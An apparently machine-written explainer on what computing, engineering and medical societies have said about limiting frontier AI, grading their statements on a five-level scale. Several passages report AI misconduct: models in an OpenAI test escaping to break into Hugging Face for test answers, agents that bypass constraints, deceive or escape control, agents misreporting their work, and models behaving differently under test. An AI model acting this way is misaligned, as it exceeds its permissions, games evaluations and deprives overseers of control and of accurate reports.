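# Professional and scientific societies and limits on advanced AI

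## What are professional and scientific societies, and what would endorsing limits on AI mean?

A professional society is a membership body for one occupation or discipline, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) or the American Bar Association (ABA). A national academy is a body of scientists, elected by their peers, that advises government and the public. Both publish reports or journals, hold meetings and occasionally give legislators their field's view on a public question.

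One such question is whether governments should limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Campaigners who want to slow or halt this work could benefit a good deal if a society endorsed their demand. How likely a society is to do so depends partly on who belongs to it, who funds it and whom it may speak for.

### Four kinds of body

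Computing and engineering societies are the professional societies closest to AI. The ACM has more than 100,000 members, including researchers, teachers, students and working programmers. The IEEE, an engineering society, is several times larger and also writes technical standards. People can build software without joining either one, so neither represents the whole profession, and many members work for the companies that a limit would bind. Dues cover only part of each society's budget, and conferences and publications bring in much of the rest. The ACM usually comments on legislation through a policy committee that speaks in its own name and not for every member.

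Medical associations have a stronger claim to represent a whole profession. Most US physicians do not belong to the American Medical Association (AMA). Its claim rests instead on the state associations and specialty societies that hold seats in its house of delegates, the elected assembly that votes on its policy. The AMA also earns large royalties from the billing codes that American doctors and insurers use, so it depends less on dues than most societies do.

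The ABA is a voluntary bar association, but many US states also have a compulsory bar, which lawyers must join and pay to practise. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a compulsory bar may spend members' dues on regulating the profession and improving legal services, but not on political causes outside that purpose, such as a nuclear weapons freeze initiative. A compulsory bar that backed a limit on AI would probably meet the same objection, but the ABA would not, since lawyers who dislike its policy can leave.

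National academies are small by comparison. The US National Academy of Sciences has a few thousand members, and its 1863 charter from Congress requires it to advise the government on request. Federal agencies and foundations fund most of the studies it runs with the national academies of engineering and medicine. The main product is the consensus study, a reviewed report by an expert committee, and the elected members do not vote on its findings. An academy can therefore offer a campaign authority on a point of evidence, but it has few members to mobilise.

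### How a society differs from other organisations

A company can act on AI directly. If an AI developer puts off a training run, the run does not happen. A society trains no models and can stop nothing, and its word counts for something mainly because it has less to sell. A union bargains with employers over pay and conditions, whereas most societies have managers and staff among the same members and bargain with nobody. (The line is not clean. The British Medical Association is a professional body and a trade union at once.)

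A campaign group such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that has organised several public appeals on AI, attracts people who already share its aims. People join the ACM for its conferences or the ABA for its specialist sections, so supporters of a resolution on AI have to win over members who didn't join for that cause. This makes a society slow and often timid, but it also makes a vote in favour informative, whereas a legislator learns almost nothing new from a campaign group's support for its own demand.

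A list of signatories can gather impressive names within weeks, but it records only who signed, not how many declined or why. Some signatories may also have doubts about the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed a July 2026 appeal, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. A list also has no staff to follow it up once the press coverage ends. A society that adopts a text has a policy office that can keep citing it, although disagreements among members may have softened the wording.

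A campaign would look for existing organisations because they already have members, meetings where motions can be heard, money, paid staff, and established contacts in legislatures. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s grew this way. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote its founding call in 1980, asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her allies promoted it through churches, unions, town meetings and professional groups. The US House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, though neither superpower froze its arsenal.

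### A scale for positions on AI

"Endorsement" can refer to acts that carry very different weight. A society's president may sign an open letter as a private person, its journal may run an editorial, or the society may add its name to a coalition. The most binding form is a position statement, which is a text formally adopted by the society or by a committee authorized to speak for it. Each society has its own rules for adopting one, and a proposal can fail at several points in the process.

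Texts on AI vary in content as much as in form. They share a vocabulary of safety, responsibility and human oversight but call for quite different things. The five-level scale below sorts them by the action proposed. The sample sentences are invented.

1. Guidance on using AI at work. "Members who draft documents with an AI system should check every citation before they file."
2. Principles for developers. "Developers should test their systems for bias and publish the results before release."
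3. Recognition of catastrophic risk. "The Society recognises that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause deaths on a very large scale."
4. Support for the means to slow development. "The Society urges governments to fund the verification methods, and to create the legal powers, that they would need in order to slow frontier AI."
5. A call for a limit, pause or ban. "The Society calls on governments to prohibit the training of more capable systems until independent scientists agree that people can control them."

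Levels 1 to 3 do not call for any change in the pace of AI development. A society can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still recommend only more research. Endorsing limits, in any useful sense, starts at level 4. Level 4 is still far from level 5, because members who disagree about whether anyone should slow down can agree that governments should have the option. Level 5 includes a moratorium, which halts an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Scientists have called for moratoriums in other fields.

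A text belongs at the highest level its request reaches, whatever its supporters call it. Supporters of limits often avoid the word "ban", and some opponents of a pause want rules that would block particular training runs.

### The limits now under discussion

The plainest level 5 text calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. FLI launched it in October 2025, and The Jakarta Post's *AI experts politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported it on the 22nd. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the one-sentence statement in full. The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once there was also "strong public buy-in". The signatories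 include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But a prohibition that lasts until stated conditions are met is a moratorium by the ordinary definition, and members of a society would debate it as one.

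The statement does not name anyone to judge whether a broad scientific consensus exists. National academies routinely assess what scientists agree on, so an academy could take part in such a scheme without endorsing it. Public buy-in, the other condition, is harder to establish. Hardin reports an FLI poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's Max Tegmark cited the last figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which does not follow. The 64% figure is the best one to use here, though a campaign group published it alongside its own appeal.

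A month before, more than 200 public figures had asked governments for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). They included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. A red line also counts as a limit, though a narrower one than a ban on a whole class of systems.

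The appeal that Sawyer signed with reservations, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 1,386 signatories argue that such research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder noted, they do not ask for a stop or a pause.

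That is level 4 almost word for word. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A computing society whose members work at these companies could make the same request without going further than some of the companies' own leaders have. It would still have to settle questions the signatories left open. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

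National leaders have not gone as far. On 21 September 2026, 22 of them signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most were prime ministers, although people often describe the document as a call by heads of state. The others included three foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission. The signatories called on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

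Such an institution would help anyone who later wanted to slow development, which brings the third request close to level 4. But the leaders did not ask anyone to slow down or prepare to, and they wrote of "serious risks to safety and security", not catastrophe. Level 3 is fair, perhaps slightly generous. The list of names has a larger gap, since the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing at the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026).

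### Why limits became a mainstream question in 2026

Events drove much of the push for limits on AI. In July 2026 AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by The Decoder, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers. In September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment, meaning AI behaviour in line with human intentions.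 A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay was partial, since smaller-scale research continued inside the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

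The company employees had addressed their request to the US government, which took the opposite position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body before the Security Council but accepted cooperation on best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Campaigners therefore have an obvious reason to seek support from the ABA, the AMA and the US academies, which have long-standing access to Congress and federal agencies.

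By early December, people who want a slowdown disagreed fairly sharply. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation, including mandatory testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would also block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his list as a floor and opposes a broad federal override of other AI laws. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. Under the text-first rule, his thresholds still belong at level 5. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter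 than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported.

Others think this falls well short. In September, Aguirre, who heads FLI, had already asked every country to require licenses before development and before release, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, another name for automated AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

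Much of the dispute between Lifland and Amodei is about how long the safety problem will take to solve. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, so a domestic law would probably not be enough. He reads Amodei as thinking that the right choices at home could be nearly enough. A society that resolved only to "support pacing" would not have said which of them it agreed with, and its members might not notice the ambiguity until a legislator asked about it.

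## What have computing and engineering societies said about advanced AI?

No computing or engineering society seems to have resolved to support pacing. Since 2023 the main societies have written a good deal about AI, nearly all of it at level 2 of the position scale, which holds that developers should test their systems, document them and answer for the harm those systems do. There are two partial exceptions. In 2025 a European committee of the ACM published a paper that discusses how AI could escape human control. In 2026 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) urged Congress to prohibit AI in critical uses unless it meets certain conditions. Neither body called for slowing the development of more capable systems.

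Much of what computing and engineering societies have said about advanced AI dates from 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. ChatGPT had been released less than four months earlier, and legislators wanted to understand it. The IEEE and the leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, soon published their own views, without endorsing the pause or arguing against it.

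### The ACM

In 2023, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute and Francesca Rossi of IBM wrote a brief for the ACM's Technology Policy Council on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), they begin by saying that rapid commercialization poses large-scale risks to "individuals, society, and the planet". They write that reducing those risks requires a rapid, internationally coordinated response.

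On its own, that sentence could count as level 3, and a determined campaigner could argue for level 4. The recommendations are milder. According to the summary by ACM SIGAI (2023), the society's special interest group on AI, policymakers should address risks "by design", regulate every stage from design to deployment, and govern the whole supply chain. The controls on each company, which include legal liability, should match the scope and scale of the risks its products pose. A strict regulator could use these powers to slow a company down, but Leslie and Rossi do not propose them for that purpose.

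Leslie also explained that people had long been familiar with many of these risks at a smaller scale. The worry about superintelligence is nearly the opposite, since it concerns a danger with no smaller version to learn from. The brief belongs at Level 2, despite its opening.

Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, welcomed the brief but called it vague about solutions, though he acknowledged that a three-page document could hardly avoid this. He argued that legislatures seldom act unless someone asks them to pass specific legislation. Even in one of the more specific passages, on liability for acquiring and using training data lawfully, he wanted to know which policymakers should change which laws, about which kinds of liability, and for whom. A call for international coordination is also vague unless it specifies which governments should meet and what they should agree to. Levine suspected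 that the ACM might lack deep expertise in politics and economics, which would make it hard for the organization to supply these details itself.

The same council had issued principles for the development, deployment and use of generative AI on 27 June 2023. The limits they mention apply to deployment and use. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), co-author Jeanna Matthews did not object to people asking ChatGPT for a poem, or for smooth prose on a subject they know well enough to catch the errors. She and her co-authors wanted the United States to regulate certain high-risk uses.

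This difference recurs in nearly everything the societies have written. Limits on use restrict what a hospital or a bank may do with a model, while limits on frontier development restrict which models OpenAI or Anthropic may train. A society can support limits on use without taking any view on limits on development. The principles therefore stay at level 2, although a hurried reader could mistake them for something stronger.

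Other ACM texts have less to do with frontier AI. ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023) announced principles for tools that detect AI-generated content, in response to worries about fake images and cheating students. ACM's policy on authorship is clearly level 1. It gives researchers expectations for responsible use "rather than attempt to limit" their use of AI, as quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules for an ACM conference on computing education.

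#### The European committee's paper on AI agents

The ACM's Europe Technology Policy Committee came closest to the usual case for limits. In its paper on agentic AI, the committee defines these systems as ones that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Jun Pang, a co-author of the paper, said in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that people steer ChatGPT, whereas an agent is more like a co-worker who takes initiative, sometimes in ways nobody asked for.

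Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, write that AI agents can evolve unpredictably and operate beyond meaningful human control. An agent with misaligned or badly specified objectives can take dangerous shortcuts, bypass constraints or act deceptively. The break-in at Hugging Face nine months later fits the first two of these behaviors fairly well.

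The paper also has a chapter on how self-optimizing technologies could escape human control, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). Gerhard Schimpf, another co-author, said that people would have considered such a prediction science fiction fifteen years earlier, but that the technology and its risks were now real.

The committee accepts that people could lose control of these systems, which is half of the argument about catastrophe, but it is more restrained about the other half, the scale of the harm. Bellogín and colleagues emphasise lost jobs, market concentration, cyberattacks, disinformation and emotional dependence on AI companions. These harms are serious, but far less so than deaths on a very large scale. Level 3 seems fair if the loss of control counts for more than the list of consequences, though a stricter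 reader could put the paper at level 2.

The committee wants EU legislators to amend and add to the AI Act, the union's main law on AI, and to govern agents while they are running. Pang explains that the present rules are static. They are based on the assumption that people can still understand and manage a system's behaviour after it is approved. An agent may change or meet other agents, so a single assessment before release is not enough, and regulators will probably need to keep supervising it.

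Supervision of this kind could help someone who later wanted to slow development, because a regulator who watches a system in operation is better placed to restrict it. But it would mostly cover deployed systems. Automated AI research takes place inside the companies, often with unreleased models, so rules designed for deployed agents might never cover it. This is the main reason not to place the paper at level 4.

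Seven members of a subcommittee on autonomous systems wrote the paper, and the ACM's European policy committee presents it as a starting point for debate. The ACM promoted it in a press release from New York, so the parent society was at least willing to have its name attached. A campaigner could fairly say that the European committee had published a warning about human control, but it would be too strong to say that the ACM itself had issued one.

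The committee does pay attention to the rules for general-purpose models. ACM (2025) told members that summer about the "impact" of its recommendations on the EU's code of practice for such models. The claim of influence is ACM's own, but it shows which officials the committee is trying to reach.

#### The ACM in 2026

In June 2026 the ACM addressed agentic AI again in a brief on gaps in accountability. The ACM does not appear to have published a position on any of the events that followed, from the break-in at Hugging Face in July to Anthropic's delay in November.

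The ACM scheduled its first AI summit in Atlanta for 30 August to 2 September, about seven weeks after the break-in. The organisers planned to explore how AI can "responsibly advance scientific discovery, innovation, and human expression", and the agenda included frontier model design, governance, ethics and the future of work. A speaker may well have raised pacing, but a conference session does not commit the society to anything. The announcement does show that the ACM starts from the expectation that AI will advance and wants it to do so responsibly.

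### The IEEE

Three parts of the IEEE published texts on AI in 2023, but only *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS)* (2023), a position statement of 6 April, states the position of the whole organisation. It came out about two weeks after the pause letter but does not refer to it.

The IEEE asks developers and operators to follow eight principles, including human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability. Most are broad enough for any AI company to accept, but two are strict. One requires that people "always" be able to discover the basis of a particular decision. The other requires creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks". No frontier developer meets either standard. Researchers cannot reliably trace why a large language model gave one answer and not another, and a general-purpose system has more possible misuses than anyone could list.

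A campaigner could therefore make a decent argument that, by the IEEE's own principles, companies should not be building these systems yet, but the IEEE did not draw that conclusion. It attached no consequence to breaching the principles, and in the same statement it supported the development of AI technology. The statement, which is level 2, recommends education, technical standards and certification schemes, some of which the IEEE itself provides.

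The IEEE Standards Association, the part of the IEEE that writes technical standards, took a more anxious tone in its *Communique of the IEEE Standards Association on Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, published on 19 June 2023. The communique expressed "deep concern" that current AI technologies were "far from mature and trustworthy", and fear that flawed systems would become part of daily life before the necessary safeguards existed.

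That is an argument about timing, namely that deployment is moving faster than protection. One obvious response would be to delay deployment until protection catches up. The Standards Association instead asked developers for detailed information about their models, including training material, architecture, guardrails and data handling. It also pointed to standards under development, such as one for fail-safe design in autonomous systems. This document is therefore also level 2. The association wrote it with Thomas Coughlin, then the IEEE's president-elect, but it carries a disclaimer that it represents the judgement of a group of expert members and not necessarily the views of the IEEE.

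#### What IEEE-USA asked of the US government

IEEE-USA's *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed of the three and the most useful to a campaign. IEEE-USA represents the IEEE's US members, who numbered nearly 150,000 at the time. Its AI policy committee drafted the statement, and its board of directors adopted it on 17 November 2023. The statement carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the IEEE as a whole.

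IEEE-USA wants proper vetting of any AI system that is likely to cause individual or societal harm. It asks the US government to do a long list of things, several of which matter to the debate about limits:

- pass laws that hold designers, developers or deployers accountable for harm, and prevent immunity from liability
- clarify whether outsiders may reverse engineer, modify and evaluate proprietary systems
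- require organisations to audit the effects of their automated decision systems
- weigh the cooperative strengths of open-source AI against the risk of giving people access to harmful capabilities that scale
- develop ways to identify features of AI systems that could make current tests misleading
- lead international cooperation towards a "comprehensive and interoperable governance scheme or entity"

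The request about misleading tests may be the most important. If a law set capability thresholds of the kind Amodei proposed, a model might behave differently under test, or the test might measure the wrong thing. The company and the regulator could then both believe the model was safe when it was not. An international agreement would have the same weakness. IEEE-USA was asking for part of what is needed to enforce a limit three years before the limit became a mainstream proposal.

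The last request also resembles the institution that 22 national leaders asked UN members to explore in September 2026. But IEEE-USA's version is mainly about harmonising good practice and has no capability thresholds.

IEEE-USA's statement is not level 4 because it asked for tools to help people trust AI and hold its makers responsible, rather than to slow AI down. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for some similar tools because society may need "the option to buy time". The company employees who signed it saw competition as an obstacle to slowing down, whereas IEEE-USA called for more investment in AI "to remain competitive". IEEE-USA also wanted risk frameworks that do not hamper innovation, and wanted government to look to existing law for models before writing new rules for AI.

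The statement would reach level 4 if it added one sentence asking for testing and verification methods that governments could use to slow frontier AI. That sentence would be easy to write, but it would be harder to explain to the board how it fits with the request for more investment. The two requests are compatible, since a government could fund AI research generously and still want the power to hold back particular training runs.

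All three IEEE texts are at least three years old and concern the systems of 2023. They are decent evidence of how the organisation reasons, but a campaigner who wants its view of automated AI research would do better to ask the IEEE than to quote these texts.

### AAAI's presidents

The AAAI letter is the closest thing to a reply to FLI from the leaders of the research field. Its 19 signatories were AAAI's president at the time, Rossi, who also co-wrote the ACM's brief; the president-elect; and 17 former presidents going back to 1980. They signed as individuals, and the letter states that their views do not necessarily reflect those of their institutions. Neither the letter nor a later AAAI survey of researchers' views is a position adopted by the society.

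The signatories offered a "balanced perspective" and never mentioned a pause. The concerns they listed were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They did not list loss of human control, but they encouraged AAAI and its members to expand their work on AI safety and study longer-term effects on society. They also thought AI itself could help provide oversight and guardrails in some cases.

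Their requests to government and industry were mostly about research. They asked governments to pay for scientists to work on large models, encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise, and to be open about their efforts in safety and fairness. Regulating applications is again a limit on use. If AAAI had adopted the letter, it would be at level 2.

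Fourteen of the 19 signatories listed a university affiliation and only three listed a corporate employer (IBM, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase's AI research group), so the letter cannot be dismissed as industry lobbying. It does ask for money and access that would help university researchers, but that does not make the requests wrong, since independent scientists can hardly check a model they cannot study. The group might support a stronger text if it called for verification research with public funding and access to frontier models, because this would give them much of what they had already requested.

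### The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society

HFES is small, with a little over 3,000 members. They are psychologists, engineers and others who study how people work with machines, and they have researched automation for decades. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* uses stronger language than any of the larger bodies has used.

HFES was responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, now called the Department of War. In HFES's account, the government pressed Anthropic to allow unconstrained military use of its AI, and Anthropic replied that the technology was not suitable for autonomous operations or mass surveillance. Anthropic then lost its government contracts and was labelled a supply chain risk by the government. HFES agreed with Anthropic on the technical question and said that the punishment suggested "a reckless disregard" for safety and effectiveness.

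It then urged Congress to prohibit the use of AI in critical applications such as defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport unless the AI has certain safeguards and has passed careful tests. The safeguards must support human oversight, keep the AI accountable to human decision makers and protect it from attack or manipulation. The tests must take place in the setting where the AI will be used, and must check whether the people who monitor it can understand its actions and respond to its errors.

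On its wording alone, the HFES proposal is level 5, because HFES asks a named legislature for a conditional prohibition. Read literally, the proposal would prohibit any hospital AI that doesn't meet its conditions, which could include the systems that AAAI's presidents praised for their part in thousands of daily cancer screenings. But it limits only use, so it doesn't endorse any limits on frontier development. Anthropic or OpenAI could still train a model of any capability, as long as nobody put it in charge of an aircraft or a power grid without the safeguards.

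The text reads like HFES policy, but its status is less clear. It appears among the society's news, uses "we" throughout and ends with a description of HFES, all of which suggest an organisation's view rather than a personal opinion. However, it names no author and no committee or board that adopted it. It is also undated, though its references run into February 2026. It can fairly be called a statement published by HFES, but calling it an adopted position would require confirmation from the society.

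#### Unreliable AI and uncontrollable AI

HFES and the IEEE Standards Association distrust AI mainly because it is not good enough. HFES says it is not intelligent enough to perform reliably in complex settings where lives are at stake. The usual case for limiting frontier AI, by contrast, is that future systems will be so capable that people cannot control them. Both concerns can be justified, because a system might be able to break into a company's servers and still be too erratic to run a hospital ward. But they lead to different policies. A society concerned only about reliability has a reason to want more development, since a more reliable model would answer much of its complaint, whereas more capable models could make the control problem worse.

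The claim that AI lacks intelligence is also the more likely of the two to become outdated. HFES supports it with papers from 2021 and 2023, and much has changed since. Its evidence that agents are unreliable is stronger because it cites 2026 research on AI systems disclosing sensitive information, taking destructive actions and giving misleading reports of what they have done.

The most useful part of the HFES argument for campaigners may be its evidence on human supervision. It cites a 2021 study by the US National Academies, which found that people who supervise automation often understand it poorly, lose track of the situation, perform worse when they have to intervene, and lose skills of their own. Level 2 texts on AI commonly propose human oversight as a remedy, and this research suggests that it may work less well than they assume. HFES concludes that designers must make AI easier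 to supervise. Someone worried about superintelligence could reasonably extend the argument to systems too fast or too complex for anyone to supervise, but HFES does not do so.

The table sets out the main texts in rough order of date.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Main request, and to whom | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Position on autonomous intelligent systems | IEEE | Developers and operators should follow eight ethical principles | 2 |
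| 2023, after the pause letter | Letter on managing progress in AI | 19 AAAI leaders, as individuals | Governments should fund research and regulate applications; companies should open models to universities | 2, but not a society position |
| June 2023 | Communique on generative AI | IEEE SA | Developers should disclose how they build and safeguard their models | 2 |
| June 2023 | Principles on generative AI | ACM Technology Policy Council | US policymakers should regulate high-risk uses | 2 |
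| Summer 2023 | Brief on generative AI | ACM Technology Policy Council | Policymakers should regulate from design to deployment and coordinate internationally | 2 |
| November 2023 | Position on AI governance | IEEE-USA board | The US government should establish liability, vetting, better tests and international cooperation, and invest in AI | 2 |
| October 2025 | Paper on agentic AI | ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee | EU legislators should amend the AI Act and supervise agents in operation | 3, on a generous reading |
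| 2026 | Statement on AI in critical applications | HFES, adopting body not named | Congress should prohibit critical uses that lack safeguards and testing | 5 for use; no limit on development |

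## What have medical associations said about advanced AI?

Medical associations have adopted many AI policies since 2025, almost all about patient care. Neither the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, nor the AMA appears to have recognised a catastrophic risk from AI in a formal policy, and no medical association appears to have backed a pause. Individual doctors have gone further. In May 2023, less than two months after FLI's pause letter, five doctors and public health experts called in a peer-reviewed journal for a moratorium on self-improving AI.

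### The World Medical Association

The general assembly of the World Medical Association (WMA) adopted its main text on AI in Porto in October 2025. The WMA (2025) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI designed to support human capabilities in healthcare, not replace them. It says it chose the term partly to make its advocacy more effective with policymakers and regulators who "default to the broader term AI".

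The central demand is for a "physician in the loop", meaning a licensed physician who reviews every AI output before it affects a patient's care and keeps final authority over it. Doctors also keep final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, although the WMA wants developers and healthcare organisations to share legal liability in proportion to their roles. Giving doctors final responsibility is slightly at odds with sharing liability, because it makes them obvious targets for lawsuits.

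The WMA's rule requires a physician to review every result that affects care, but it isn't clear how strictly the WMA means this. In its preamble, it accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, as long as a human remains accountable. A program that sorts thousands of scans overnight could satisfy the preamble and still break the rule. Hospitals will probably have a financial reason to prefer the looser reading as the programs improve.

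The WMA also makes requests of developers and regulators. It wants developers to show that a system works in real clinical settings before hospitals adopt it widely, and it wants monitoring and audits afterwards. It asks that nobody make the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment. It also asks doctors to keep up the skills they would need if the AI failed. The statement is level 2 on the position scale, but it also includes a fair amount of level 1 guidance.

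The WMA mentions the general-purpose models at the centre of the debate about limits only in the appendix. It defines "foundational models" as broad models that underpin many healthcare applications and so need continuing, healthcare-specific oversight. That is reasonable for a model used in medical software, but it doesn't cover anything else the same model might do, such as break into a company's servers.

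A year later, in Rotterdam, the general assembly adopted a statement on false health information. The WMA (2026) warned that AI tools let people create and spread false claims and medical deepfakes on an unprecedented scale, and that the problem would probably get worse as the tools advanced. It asked companies that run chatbots to moderate health content more strictly and make more use of verified information. It also asked national health authorities to press social media platforms to disclose AI-generated content, and to consider legal action against platforms that do not comply.

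This is also level 2. The WMA expects better AI to make the problem worse, but its remedies concern what the tools publish, not how fast developers improve them. It is unclear whether the Rotterdam assembly adopted anything else on AI.

### The American Medical Association

The AMA also prefers the term "augmented intelligence". At an annual meeting, apparently in June 2024, its delegates debated a trustees' report on AI and two resolutions. One resolution would have made "augmented intelligence" the official term, and the other concerned insurers that use AI to decide which care is medically necessary. According to The Hospitalist, the delegates could not reach consensus and postponed the decisions until November.

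#### Insurance decisions and clinical advice

In June 2026, AMA delegates adopted policies on insurers and clinical software. The AMA now opposes insurers using autonomous or semiautonomous AI in place of a physician's review when deciding whether to cover treatment. It will press insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal. It also wants regular audits, including whenever an AI model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly.

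Doctors and patients largely share the same interests here. An insurer's unexplained refusal can delay a patient's treatment, and the doctor must then contest it without knowing the reasons. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* cites a 2025 AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' increasing reliance on AI to approve or refuse treatment in advance.

This is also the firmest restriction on AI in the AMA's recent policy. If legislators adopted it, no insurer could let an AI system replace a physician's review. Like the HFES proposal on critical applications, it is level 5 for a particular use and does not limit development.

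The AMA asks for less for clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to a doctor. It plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards that would let doctors see and evaluate the evidence behind a suggestion. These standards would protect doctors from relying on advice they cannot check, and protect patients from the results. This position is level 2.

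Some of the June policy came from the Texas Medical Association. It had voted at its own 2026 meeting to oppose AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool and asked its delegation to propose the same at the AMA, Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The resulting AMA policy requires such tools to work at the direction of the treating physician and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. In 2025 the Texas association had also successfully backed a state law that prevents insurers from using AI to decide, "wholly or partly", that care is unnecessary. Campaigners for limits on frontier AI would like similar help from a state society, but the Texas doctors were responding to a problem they had encountered at work.

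#### AI agents in the clinic

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 for agentic AI is more open to systems that act on their own. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Kallur, in a summary for the National Law Review, lists the four questions that the AMA wants healthcare providers to ask:

- What clinical function does the AI perform?
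- What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may the AI do, and under whose oversight?
- Who is responsible for the risks and the outcomes?

Providers should keep reassessing the evidence and the degree of oversight as they learn how the system performs. The framework is level 1 and not binding. It mostly helps hospitals and clinics that want to use agents carefully. Patients benefit if providers take the questions seriously.

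A supporter of limits might still find the principle useful. Applied to frontier development, it would require a company to produce evidence of control before giving a system more freedom to act. But the AMA applies the principle only to clinical functions, and the principle also allows an AI system's authority to grow. In June the AMA had described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Delegates may eventually have to decide how to treat a system that has earned substantial authority but isn't a physician.

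#### Liability

On 9 November 2026, the AMA's house of delegates adopted a policy on liability for clinical AI. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws protecting doctors from lawsuits for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. When a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable, not the physician. Вести.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of an Axios report, adds that the AMA wants institutions to be liable if they require their staff to use AI.

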